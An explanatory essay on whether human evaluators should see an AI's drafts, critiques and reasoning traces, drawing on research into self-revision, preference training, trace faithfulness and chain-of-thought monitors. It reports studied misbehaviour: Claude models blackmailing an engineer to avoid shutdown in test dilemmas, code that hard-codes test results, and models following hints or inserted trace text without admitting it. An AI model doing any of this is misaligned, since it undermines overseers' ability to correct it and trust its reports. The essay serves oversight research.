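# Should human overseers see the draft an AI revised before judging its final answer?

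## What could an evaluator be shown, and what is being judged?

Large language models are computer programs that write text in reply to a request. People use them for tasks such as medical questions, legal work and programming, and some of the answers are wrong or dangerous. Companies that build or deploy these models therefore have people, called evaluators or overseers, read the output and decide whether it is acceptable. An ordinary user deciding whether to trust an answer is in a similar position, usually with less time and expertise.

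Many AI systems draft an answer, check it for faults and revise it before giving the user only the final version. The draft still exists, at least for a while, so an evaluator could read it too. Reading it might help the evaluator notice a weakness that survived the revision, but it might also influence their view of a final version that deserves a fresh reading.

### How a model drafts and revises

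Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, describe the loop in a very plain form. One model does all the work without any extra training, and only its instructions change from step to step:

1. The model receives the user's request and writes a complete answer, the draft.
2. The model receives the request and the draft, with an instruction to find faults, and writes a critique.
3. The model receives the request, the draft and the critique, and writes a new version.
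4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the system reaches a set number of rounds, or until the critique contains a signal that nothing is left to fix. The experiments in *Self-Refine* allowed four rounds at most.
5. The last version goes to the user as the final answer.

Madaan and colleagues prompt for critiques that identify a particular passage and propose a concrete change. In one of their examples, the draft is a short program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The critique is that the program is slow and should use the formula N(N+1)/2, and the model rewrites it accordingly.

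They write the rewriting step as

y₍t+1₎ = M(p ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ y₍t₎ ‖ fb₍t₎)

where M is the model, p the instruction to revise, x the request, y₀ the draft, y₍t₎ the version after t rounds and fb₍t₎ the critique of that version; the bars join the texts end to end. So the model has every earlier version and every critique in front of it each time it rewrites, which is meant to keep it from repeating old mistakes. The reader of the final answer has none of this.

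In some variants of this loop, a second model writes the critique. Developers can also run the loop during training and teach a model from the revised answers, as Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, did in its Constitutional AI method. Current models also do much similar work without an outside loop, in text they write before they answer. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* describes how Claude tries approaches, checks intermediate results and "abandons paths that do not hold up". Such text may contain a complete draft, part of one, or only a plan.

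### A running example

Suppose a user asks whether they can take paracetamol with a cold remedy. In the draft, the model says yes, wrongly gives 6 g a day as the maximum adult dose, and overlooks that the remedy contains paracetamol. In the critique, the model points out only the duplicated ingredient. The final answer adds a warning about the ingredient but keeps the 6 g limit.

That limit is unsafe, and the revision left it in place. *Paracetamol for adults*, from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), sets a maximum of eight 500 mg tablets, or four 1 g tablets, in 24 hours. Both come to 4 g, the same limit given by NHS Fife (2025), a Scottish health board. The final answer therefore allows 50% more than the maximum, and too much paracetamol can damage the liver. The revision did fix another dangerous fault, and the warning it added is sound, since the NHS advises against taking paracetamol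 alongside other medicines that contain it, such as cold and flu remedies.

An evaluator could see several other texts alongside this final answer. The last two rows below add material to the story that a system might not produce.

| Material | What it is | In the paracetamol case |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | A complete answer that the model wrote and then revised | "Yes", up to 6 g a day, no mention of the remedy's ingredients |
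| Critique | A text, by the same model or another, that names faults in an answer | The remedy also contains paracetamol |
| Rejected output | An alternative answer that the system generated but did not choose | Perhaps a separate attempt with the correct limit of 4 g |
| Reasoning trace | The text a model writes before its final answer, also called its chain of thought | Perhaps a passage in which the model considers 4 g and settles on 6 g |

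The revision history consists of the draft, the critiques and any versions in between. It excludes rejected outputs, because the AI did not develop the final answer from them.

### Judging the answer and judging the model

An evaluator reading the paracetamol answer may be judging whether the text is safe and correct (an answer judgement) or how the model that wrote it tends to behave (a model judgement). A draft that is irrelevant to the answer judgement can still be important to the model judgement.

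A pharmacist who knows the 4 g limit will reject the final answer as soon as they see the figure of 6 g, and seeing the draft could not make that verdict more correct. But a company considering the same model for a pharmacy's chat service can learn from the draft that the model missed a duplicated ingredient at the first attempt, and from the critique that the model's own checking let an excessive dose through. If the company later drops the critique step to save money, its customers will receive the model's first attempts.

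The difference between judging the answer and judging the model would be clearer if the revision had also corrected the dose. The final answer would then be sound, and the evaluator should accept it, however alarming the draft. An evaluator who rejected it because of the draft would be wrong about the answer, though their worry about the model would be reasonable. A form with a single "safe" or "unsafe" rating makes it easy to confuse the two judgements.

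Most evaluators are not pharmacists, though. If they don't know the dose limit, the earlier material might affect even their judgement of the answer. They could decide to look the figure up after seeing that the critique never mentioned the dose, or they could assume the answer had already been checked because the model had found and fixed a mistake. Experiments would have to show which happens more often, and they need a good way to score the results.

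### Why accuracy is not enough

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. The theory is a statistical account of how observers tell a signal, here a flaw, from background noise. It requires both the hit rate, which is the share of flawed answers that the evaluator flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound answers that the evaluator flags.

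Consider 100 answers, 50 flawed and 50 sound, and two imaginary evaluators who each read all of them.

| | Flawed answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 20 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 40% | 10% | 65 of 100 |
| Evaluator B | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 90% | 60% | 65 of 100 |

Suppose evaluators A and B are both right 65% of the time, but A lets 30 flawed answers through, while B lets through only 5 and holds back 30 sound ones. If A and B were the same person, first without the model's critiques and then with them, anyone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the critiques had no effect, even though they had made this person far more suspicious.

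Signal detection theory separates suspicion from skill. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the standard formulas, in which H is the hit rate, FA the false-alarm rate and Φ⁻¹ the function that converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(FA)]

The first quantity, d′, measures how well the evaluator tells flawed answers from sound ones. The second, c, measures how reluctant the evaluator is to flag anything. A and B both have a d′ of about 1.03, but c is about 0.77 for A and −0.77 for B. They differ only in that B is more willing to flag answers. B would still score higher on a test that counted only hits, so such a test, in the paper's phrase, "rewards suspicion".

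Accuracy also depends on how many of the answers are flawed. If only 10 of the 100 answers were flawed and both evaluators kept their rates, A would be right on 85 and B on 45. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would be right on 90 but would catch no flaws. This matters because an experiment may use a much higher share of flawed answers than an evaluator meets at work. The right level of suspicion depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm, and a missed overdose does far more harm than a delayed answer about cold remedies.

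Real data also show that groups with equal accuracy can behave differently. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), high-school graduates judged a model's answers to hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong. One group also read the model's reasoning trace, and another read arguments for and against each answer. Both groups were 60.4% accurate, but the trace readers rejected 46.0% of the wrong answers (hits) and 25.0% of the right ones (false alarms), while the other group rejected 53.1% and 32.3%. With 25 people in each group and four wrong answers per person, the difference in hits is about seven verdicts in a hundred, which is weak evidence that one kind of material is better than the other.

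An evaluator can score a hit by rejecting a flawed answer for the wrong reason. For example, they might reject the paracetamol answer because its warning about the cold remedy seems too brief, and never notice the 6 g. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), in which language models rather than people act as overseers, also records a "right-reason hit" when the overseer rejects a flawed item and names its actual flaw. The same check would suit human evaluators, especially those who have just read a critique of some other fault.

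### What people see today

An evaluator's access to drafts depends on who runs the revision. A business that builds its own loop, like the one in *Self-Refine*, has each draft and critique as a separate text and can show them to anyone. When the model revises within its reasoning, the developer decides what to reveal, and the leading American developers show their customers a summary at most.

Anthropic states that customers see "never the raw chain of thought", but a summary written by a different model. On newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, customers receive even the summary only if they ask for it, and on several of these models a request to repeat the internal reasoning in the answer may be refused. OpenAI's developer guide says that it also withholds the raw reasoning and returns a summary only on request. For its latest models, customers may first have to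 verify their organisation. Google also offers an optional summary for its Gemini models, without the raw reasoning. Customers therefore usually receive a final answer, sometimes with a summary of the reasoning, but no draft.

These rules apply to customers who connect their own software to the models. The developers' staff and outside testers with special access may see more. Some other models expose their full reasoning text, which is why Palod and colleagues took their reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1.

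A summary also leaves out parts of the trace. Anthropic writes that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, but if the model had briefly considered 4 g before settling on 6 g, a summary could easily omit that, even though it might be the most useful thing an evaluator could read.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would give all evaluators the same final answers, show half of them the model's earlier drafts as well, and compare the two groups' hit rates and false-alarm rates. No published experiment appears to have done this. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) reports a similar experiment. It sorts some two dozen reasoning methods into families, including iterative self-correction, which covers *Self-Refine*, but none of the six formats it tested on 50 people came from that family. Its results still suggest that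 the direct test is worth running. False-alarm rates on correct material ranged from 7.7% with plain step-by-step reasoning to 20.8% with a format that breaks a problem into smaller ones. The formats differed in length and wording as well as structure, so the cause is uncertain, but what is shown beside an answer may well affect how often people see errors that are not there.

The available evidence comes from related situations, each of which differs from the missing experiment. Psychologists have studied anchoring, in which something seen earlier pulls a judgement towards it, and contrast effects, in which it pushes the judgement away, but the earlier item need not be a previous version of the thing being judged. Other researchers have shown people critiques alongside AI answers. Those critiques usually concern the answer being judged, whereas the critique in a revision history concerns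 a draft that the model has since replaced. In the paracetamol case, the critique describes a fault that the user will never encounter. In experiments with rival answers, people see alternatives that the final answer was not developed from, and in experiments with reasoning traces, drafts are mixed with plans, calculations and false starts. A growing body of work studies monitors, which are automated systems that read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but the readers are usually language models, so the evidence is mostly about how models judge.

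## How are drafts produced, and does revision fix them?

Evaluators who read a draft need to know where it came from. Some drafts are a model's ordinary first attempts to answer a user's question. Developers produce others by provoking a model into writing something harmful or by using a weak model, and evaluators can learn little from those drafts about what a user would receive. Even an ordinary first attempt may not have influenced the final answer.

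### Constitutional AI

Anthropic built drafts, critiques and revisions into its safety training in 2022. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They wrote 16 short principles about harmlessness, their "constitution", and used them as follows:

1. They took a model trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm, and gave it a prompt designed to draw out harmful text. In their example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi.
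2. The model wrote a response, which recommended an (invented) app for the purpose.
3. They drew a principle at random and instructed the model to criticise its response accordingly. The critique was that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
4. The model rewrote the response, which now advised strongly against the idea.
5. They repeated steps 3 and 4 with newly drawn principles, to get four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts.
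6. They fine-tuned a model, which means training it further on chosen examples, using the prompts paired with the revisions. They mixed in ordinary helpful answers so that it would stay useful.

A second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own output. The fine-tuned model wrote two separate answers to each harmful prompt, rather than a draft and its revision, and another model picked the less harmful one according to a principle. Bai and colleagues used these choices, together with human choices about helpfulness, to train a preference model that scores answers. They then trained the assistant to earn higher scores.

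The loop runs before release. The finished assistant has learned to write the revised kind of answer on the first attempt, so there is no draft for users to see. A draft from step 2 is evidence of how a different model, one with no harmlessness training, responds to deliberate provocation.

Bai and colleagues scored the successive versions with preference models trained on human choices, and found that harmlessness rose with every revision while helpfulness fell. In the samples they read themselves, the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and later improvements were harder to see. They warn that preference-model scores become less trustworthy at the high end, so the later gains may be smaller than they look.

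Bai and colleagues compared revisions made after a critique with revisions made directly. The critique helped small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The largest model's critiques "often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms", yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. The researchers kept the critique step partly because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent. That benefit is doubtful if critiques are often wrong, because an evaluator who read an inaccurate critique beside a good revision would get a false account of what had been wrong with the draft.

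Anthropic has since extended the method. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They built a training set of conversations in which a user, not the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Claude wrote a response after being instructed to follow Anthropic's constitution, which by then described more fully how Claude should act. It then reviewed the whole conversation against the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response.

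Models trained on the rewritten responses misbehaved in about 1% of the test dilemmas, compared with 19% for models trained on the unrewritten ones. In a related experiment the rate before training was 22%, so training on the first drafts changed the model's behaviour very little. These drafts were not provoked, and an evaluator might have found many of them acceptable. The rates measure how the trained models behaved later, not how often a rewrite fixed a fault in its own draft. Kutasov and colleagues also expect that newer models could write and rewrite in a single step, which would leave no separate draft to show.

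### Can a model find its own mistakes?

Outside training, the case for revision rests on results like those of Madaan and colleagues. Their *Self-Refine* loop raised scores by an average of about 20 percentage points over seven tasks. The gains were large where a second look can catch an omission. For example, when the task was to write a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, GPT-4 went from 15% to 45%. In mathematics, GPT-4 gained only 0.2 points and GPT-3.5 gained none. The feedback step had failed, since ChatGPT's critique was "everything looks good" in 94% of instances. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain in mathematics rose to more than 5 points.

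*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models asked to correct their reasoning without outside feedback often fail to improve it and sometimes make it worse. Some of the successes that others had reported depended on telling the model which answers were wrong, which a user's question doesn't do.

Later work is more favourable to revision, within limits. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, reports gains both with and without outside help, though they are more consistent with it. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models without outside feedback and counted how often revision corrected a wrong answer and how often it made a right answer wrong. The table gives their results for two of the models on three kinds of question, as percentages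 of all questions. In the logic puzzles, the model must find a combination of true and false values that satisfies a formula, which is hard to find but easy to check. The reasoning questions come from BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and the expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialist knowledge.

| Questions | Model | Wrong draft, right final answer | Right draft, wrong final answer | Wrong both times |
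|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 6.4 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Reasoning, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 52.3 |
| Reasoning, multiple choice | Gemini 3 Pro | 4.0 | 2.9 | 12.0 |
| Expert, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 78.0 |
| Expert, multiple choice | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.6 | 9.3 | 55.3 |

On the logic puzzles, revision fixed most wrong drafts and made no correct ones wrong. On the multiple-choice questions, fixes and new errors nearly cancelled out for these two models, but DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite clearly improved, by about 4 to 7 points. So Huang and colleagues' finding holds in a narrower form: a model can correct itself when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. Across BBEH subtasks, revision also tended to help more where answers were easier to verify,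 although language models rated how easy that was.

It is risky to treat the last version as the best one. About one in five of Claude Haiku's wrong final answers on the multiple-choice reasoning questions replaced a correct draft, as did about one in seven of Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the expert questions. In those cases, an evaluator would have had the right answer in the revision history but no sign of which version to believe.

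A change also doesn't prove that the model found a fault. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. Stav and colleagues saw this in only one model and one game, but they suggest treating a very high revision rate as a warning that something is wrong with the instructions. They did not test long, open-ended answers such as medical advice. The paracetamol answer is probably more like the expert questions than the logic puzzles, because rereading it gives the model no new information about the dose.

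### Correcting the draft or starting again

Using a second model as the reviser can raise accuracy a great deal, but the reviser may be solving the problem afresh instead of correcting the draft. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, separated the two with a simple control. A weaker model wrote a draft, and a stronger one either revised it, answered the question without seeing it, or "revised" an empty placeholder laid out like a draft. These are the percentages of correct answers when GPT-4o-mini wrote the drafts and Gemini 3 Flash revised them:

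| Condition | Graduate-level science questions | Programming problems |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 33.3 | 28.5 |
| Stronger model revises the weaker model's draft | 87.4 | 78.1 |
| Stronger model alone | 89.9 | 43.1 |
| Stronger model revises an empty placeholder | 90.4 | 86.0 |

On the science questions, accuracy rose by 54 points between draft and revision, but the stronger model did at least as well without the draft. The rise therefore does not show that the model corrected the draft's errors. Someone reading that revision history would see a wrong answer followed by a right one and naturally assume that the first had led to the second.

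On programming problems, asking for a revision greatly improved the results even when the model received a placeholder instead of a draft. Results were 7.9 points lower with a real draft than with the placeholder. With a second pair of models, the loss was 3.1 points overall, rising from 0.6 on easy problems to 5.1 on hard ones. Ning and colleagues propose that "artifact-level anchoring" causes the loss, meaning that the reviser keeps the draft's fragile way of reading input or organising the program when it could have written something sounder. They infer this from the scores and from examples. The large gain with the placeholder also suggests that many of the direct answers failed on details such as input and output format, not on the underlying method.

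When the models swapped roles, the drafts became useful to the reviser, but its revisions made them less accurate. GPT-4o-mini got 34.3% of the science questions right by itself and 57.6% when it revised Gemini's drafts, but 89.9% of those drafts had been correct. The weaker reviser had replaced many correct answers with wrong ones. All these revisers were language models writing their own answers, so the experiment is evidence about the effects of revision and is only loosely comparable to a person judging a finished answer.

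### Drafts as training examples

A draft and its revision make a convenient pair for preference training, in which a model learns from examples of a better and a worse answer to the same request. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write drafts and a stronger model, GPT-4-turbo, improve them with as few changes as possible. Each draft became the worse, or "rejected", example and its revision the better, or "chosen", one. In one pair, the draft counts two Paris restaurants in a table that lists three, and the revision corrects the number but keeps the outline.

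The difference between draft and revision is deliberately small. Two unrelated answers differ in length, tone and layout as well as quality, and training can't isolate which of these made one better. A minimal revision removes many of the irrelevant differences. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared four sets of 32,000 pairs, and the set made from revisions produced the strongest model.

A common way to learn from such pairs is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It gives each answer y to a request x a reward

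r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π is the probability that the model in training assigns to the answer, π₀ the probability before training began, and β a constant that sets the scale. Training then reduces

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₍w₎) − r(x, y₍l₎))

in which y₍w₎ is the chosen answer, y₍l₎ the rejected one, and σ a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the chosen answer has a reward of 1 and the rejected answer has a reward of −1, the difference is 2 and the loss is about 0.13. Rewards of −1 and −3 give the same loss, even though the model has become less likely to write the chosen answer than it was at the start. The pair also doesn't show whether the chosen answer is good. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give the example of a model whose answers usually deserve 9 out of 10. If it is trained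 on pairs in which the chosen answer deserves 8 and the rejected answer deserves 6, it may get worse by imitating the chosen answers.

Researchers disagree about how good the examples have to be. According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), the quality of the chosen answers limits what the model can learn, while the quality of the rejected ones matters less. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that pairs of weak answers can be enough if one is clearly better than the other. A model trained on chosen answers from a small 3-billion-parameter model matched one trained on much stronger examples. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, applies this idea by pairing chosen answers from a 32-billion-parameter model with rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. For other pairs, the developers deliberately lowered the quality of the rejected answer because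 the contrast had been too small.

A training algorithm can learn from a pair of answers even when the chosen one is still bad, because it receives the verdict with the pair and only has to move the model in the right direction over tens of thousands of examples. An evaluator has to decide whether one final answer is good enough to release. In the paracetamol case, the revision is better than the draft because it adds the warning, and the pair could teach a model to check for duplicated ingredients, but the final answer would still allow an overdose. A worse draft would make the contrast clearer for training without making the final answer any safer. A rejected example from a much smaller model wouldn't even show the evaluator how the model under review behaves.

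### Drafts inside a reasoning trace

When a model revises within its reasoning trace, nobody hands the draft to a separate reviser, and it is harder to tell what the final answer was based on. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, devised a test for this. Their "thinking draft" is the whole reasoning trace. They call a model draft-to-answer faithful if its final answer follows strictly from that trace, and they break this down into two measurable properties:

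- **Draft reliance:** the model gives the same answer whether it writes an explanation after the trace or has to answer at once. If the answers differ, the explanation has added reasoning of its own.
- **Draft-answer consistency:** the final answer matches the conclusion stated in the trace.

Xiong and colleagues changed the conclusion at the end of a reasoning trace and let the model answer from the altered version. They either just asserted a different option or had another model write a plausible argument for it. In one example, the altered trace for a survey question about Tunisia concluded that the answer was B. The model answered B when it had to answer immediately, but when it could explain itself first, its explanation led it to answer A.

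They tested six open models on GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, and on simpler factual questions. The three models below share the same base model. R1-32B was trained to imitate a larger model's traces. OR1 is R1-32B after further training by reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that an automatic check could confirm. QwQ also had this kind of reinforcement learning. The figures are percentages, averaged over both ways of changing the conclusion.

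| Model | Reliance, GPQA | Consistency, GPQA | Reliance, simpler questions | Consistency, simpler questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-32B | 67.1 | 40.8 | 94.5 | 81.8 |
| OR1 | 66.8 | 29.9 | 78.1 | 49.6 |
| QwQ | 83.8 | 19.5 | 85.6 | 13.4 |

On the harder questions, R1-32B and OR1 changed their answer about a third of the time when they could add an explanation. All three models usually gave a final answer that differed from the altered conclusion, and the models with the extra reinforcement learning did so most often. An evaluator who read only the end of a trace with an altered conclusion would often predict the wrong final answer.

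QwQ's results show why the two measures need careful interpretation. It scores high on reliance because it gave the same answer with or without an explanation, but it mostly ignored the altered conclusion. It may have worked from the earlier part of the trace, which still supported the original answer, or settled on an answer independently of the text. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. Xiong and colleagues also accept that overriding a wrong conclusion can make a model more accurate.

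Traces can also have a strong influence on answers. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They inserted a sentence into the trace giving a reason to leave out an obvious name, in this case Einstein, and let the model carry on reasoning. When the reason was extremely hostile, the share of lists that included the expected name fell from 99.7% to 26.4% for DeepSeek R1 and from 99.8% to 8.1% for Qwen3-235B. The inserted sentence may have had so much more effect than an altered conclusion to a science question because these lists have no correct answer for the models to return to, and because the models could build on the sentence as they reasoned.

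Asking the models afterwards was a poor substitute for reading the trace, which held information that the answer and most of the explanations left out. When Hao and colleagues asked why the name was missing, DeepSeek R1's explanation mentioned the inserted hostile reason in 5.1% of cases and Qwen3-235B's in 17.9%. The other explanations usually gave a respectable but unrelated reason.

A mistake in a trace doesn't mean the answer is wrong. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that models can recover from errors inserted into their reasoning, sometimes without acknowledging them. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial arithmetic problems for which a program could check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid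 trace. More than half of those traces had sound grammar and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities from the problem, which a hurried reader could easily miss. The models had 124 million parameters, far fewer than commercial systems, so the percentage may not carry over.

Whether a draft explains a final answer therefore has to be tested, case by case if necessary. In the paracetamol example, the company could change 6 g to 4 g in the draft and rerun the revision several times. If the final answers then gave 4 g, the original error probably came from the draft. If they still gave 6 g, the model was producing the figure anew each time, and the draft would not show the evaluator how the overdose got into the answer.

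## Can a draft tell a perfect judge anything the final answer does not?

Suppose the company reruns the paracetamol revision and finds that the 6 g did come from the draft. The evaluator now knows where the error came from, but may be no better at recognising that 6 g is too much. To see how much the draft helps with recognising such errors, we can imagine a perfect judge, who knows every relevant fact and reasons without mistakes. If the draft doesn't help this judge, it can help real evaluators only because of their limitations.

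### What a trace adds to the prompt

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, work out the mathematics for automated monitors that read a model's reasoning trace. The mathematics doesn't depend on the reader being a machine. It has four ingredients:

- X is the prompt, here the user's question about paracetamol.
- Z is the reasoning trace. A draft with its critiques can take the same place.
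- O is the final answer.
- Y is the property that someone wants to detect, such as whether the answer is unsafe.

The model writes Z after reading X, then writes O after reading both. Anwar and colleagues assume that Y depends only on X and O, and most of what follows relies on that assumption.

Their trace monitor reads X and Z and has to judge an answer it has not seen. They compare it with a monitor that reads only the prompt, and write δ for the difference in accuracy. If both monitors are perfect,

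0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

The conditional mutual information, I(Y; Z | X), measures how much reading the trace, Z, reduces uncertainty about Y, on average, for someone who already knows X. If it is zero, reading the trace cannot improve accuracy. If it is positive, accuracy may improve, but the formula gives only an upper bound.

High accuracy takes a lot of information. Anwar and colleagues consider a yes-or-no property that is close to a coin toss for someone who has read only the prompt, so complete certainty would take one bit. The trace must supply at least 0.12 bits for 70% accuracy, 0.53 bits for 90% and 0.92 bits for 99%.

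Real monitors do worse than perfect ones. Their accuracy falls short by at most √(2ε), where

ε ≤ information gap + elicitation error

The information gap measures how badly the monitor predicts the final answer from the trace. Someone who had only the paracetamol draft would have to guess whether the revision would add a warning about the cold remedy, and a poor guess would add to the information gap. The elicitation error measures how badly the monitor judges an answer, even one it knows in full. Someone who didn't know that 6 g of paracetamol is too much would make this error even after reading the final answer.

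A perfect judge who reads only the trace can at best match one who reads the answer. The first judge falls furthest short when the trace leaves an important detail undecided. In one example from Anwar and colleagues, a trace describes a correct algorithm, but whether the program crashes depends on a choice the model makes only when it writes the code.

### A derivation for evaluators who have the answer

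Evaluators normally have the final answer in front of them, and the practical choice is whether to give them the draft as well. Anwar and colleagues do not state a result for this case, but one follows from their assumptions:

1. Y depends only on X and O. For someone who knows both, the probability that the answer is unsafe is therefore the same whatever the draft contained: P(Y | X, O, Z) = P(Y | X, O).
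2. It follows that I(Y; Z | X, O) = 0. Anwar and colleagues use this equation themselves, inside the proof of another result.
3. Their bound also holds for a judge who starts with X and O instead of X alone. The gain from adding the draft is then at least 0 and at most √(2 I(Y; Z | X, O)), which is also 0.

So the draft cannot make a perfect judge more accurate. It also cannot change the judge's best decision, however much worse a miss is than a false alarm, because it leaves the probabilities the same. The draft could not improve the verdict of the pharmacist who rejects the paracetamol answer on seeing 6 g.

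The derivation also implies that a draft can help a real evaluator only with the judging itself, by saving effort or making up for missing skill. An evaluator who can read the final answer doesn't have to predict it, so the information gap disappears and only the elicitation error remains. The draft does harm when the evaluator gives it too much weight.

Saving effort can matter a great deal. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. A reader with unlimited computing power could recover the enemy's plans from the coded text, so by the standard measure the decoded text adds no information. Everyone else learns the plans only from the decoded text. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to what a given reader can do with it, and by their measure computation can create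 usable information.

A reasoning trace sometimes works like the decoded text. Suppose a model writes 500 lines of code that return the expected results for the known tests and fail on everything else. A perfect judge would see this from the code. An ordinary reviewer might need an hour, or might miss it, but would understand at once if the trace contained a plan to hard-code the test results. For the same reason, Anwar and colleagues accept that a real monitor may do better with the trace than with the answer.

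### When the evaluator is judging the model

A model's disposition is a property of the model, not of one answer. Training affects the model's drafts as well as its final answers, so a draft can be evidence about the training even for someone who has read the answer. Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether their assumptions apply to properties of the model itself.

An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that 5% of a company's model versions are badly trained. These write unsafe drafts 40% of the time, and the others 5% of the time. Both kinds write unsafe final answers 1% of the time, whatever the draft was like. If the company takes one draft from each of 2,000 versions, it should expect these results:

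| | Versions | Unsafe drafts | Unsafe final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly trained | 100 | 40 | 1 |
| Well trained | 1,900 | 95 | 19 |
| All | 2,000 | 135 | 20 |

Of the 135 versions with an unsafe draft, 40 are badly trained. One unsafe draft therefore raises the probability of bad training from 5% to about 30%:

(0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.30

A safe draft lowers the probability from 5% to about 3%. If two drafts are both unsafe, the probability rises to 77%, provided the drafts are independent. Two drafts on nearly the same question would not be. An unsafe final answer leaves the probability at 5%, so a company that rated only the safety of final answers could not tell the two kinds of version apart, however many answers it read.

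In this case, an unsafe draft is no evidence about whether the final answer is safe. Of the 135 answers that followed an unsafe draft, one or two would be unsafe, which is the usual 1%. An evaluator who rejected all 135 because of their drafts would be wrong about 99% of the time.

Accuracy would be a poor measure of the draft's value here. Even after an unsafe draft, a perfect judge would guess that a version was not badly trained, because the probability of bad training would be only 30%. The judge would be right 95% of the time with or without drafts, although the bound would allow a gain of up to 22 percentage points. The draft becomes valuable when the costs of the two mistakes differ. Suppose an audit costs 10 units and always exposes bad training, while releasing a badly trained version costs 100. Without drafts, the cheapest policy is to release every version without an audit, at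 an average cost of 5. If the company audits only the versions with an unsafe draft, the average falls to about 3.7.

The rates in this example are higher than those in real data. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on about 41,000 prompts each, drawn from collections of harmful requests and attempts to get round safety training. Language models scored the trace and the answer separately. Depending on the model, between 0.02% (GPT-OSS-20B) and 3.05% (DeepMath-Zero-7B) of responses had a seriously unsafe trace but no such problem in the answer, and between 0.03% and 1.69% had an unsafe answer after a trace that passed.

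Low rates don't make an unsafe draft weaker evidence. The rise from 5% to 30% comes from the ratio of 40 to 5, and a ratio of 3.2% to 0.4% would produce the same rise. But at those rates, the evaluator would have to read about 30 drafts from a badly trained version, on average, to find an unsafe one. Provoking the model makes unsafe drafts more common, but it can also make each one weaker evidence. If a prompt is so provocative that well and badly trained versions both always produce unsafe drafts, the ratio is 1 and the draft is no evidence about training.

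### Where the assumptions fail

The perfect judge has to know the facts as well as reason well. An evaluator can look up the NHS limit, and if the trace mentions 4 g and the answer 6 g, the disagreement is a good reason to do so, though not a reason to trust either figure. Private facts are harder to check. Suppose the model could read the user's medical record, noted a liver disease in its draft, and then left it out of an answer that recommends the standard dose. An evaluator without the record could not tell from the question and the answer that the advice was dangerous, and could learn of the disease only from the draft.

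The trace often contains information the answer leaves out. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a supposedly leaked answer. In 10,506 cases the model followed the hint to a wrong answer. The hint appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of these cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, in both in 32.4% and in neither in 11.8%. The 55.4% may be too high, because Young identified mentions of the hint by searching for keywords, including "source" and "pattern", that could easily turn up by chance in thousands of words of reasoning.

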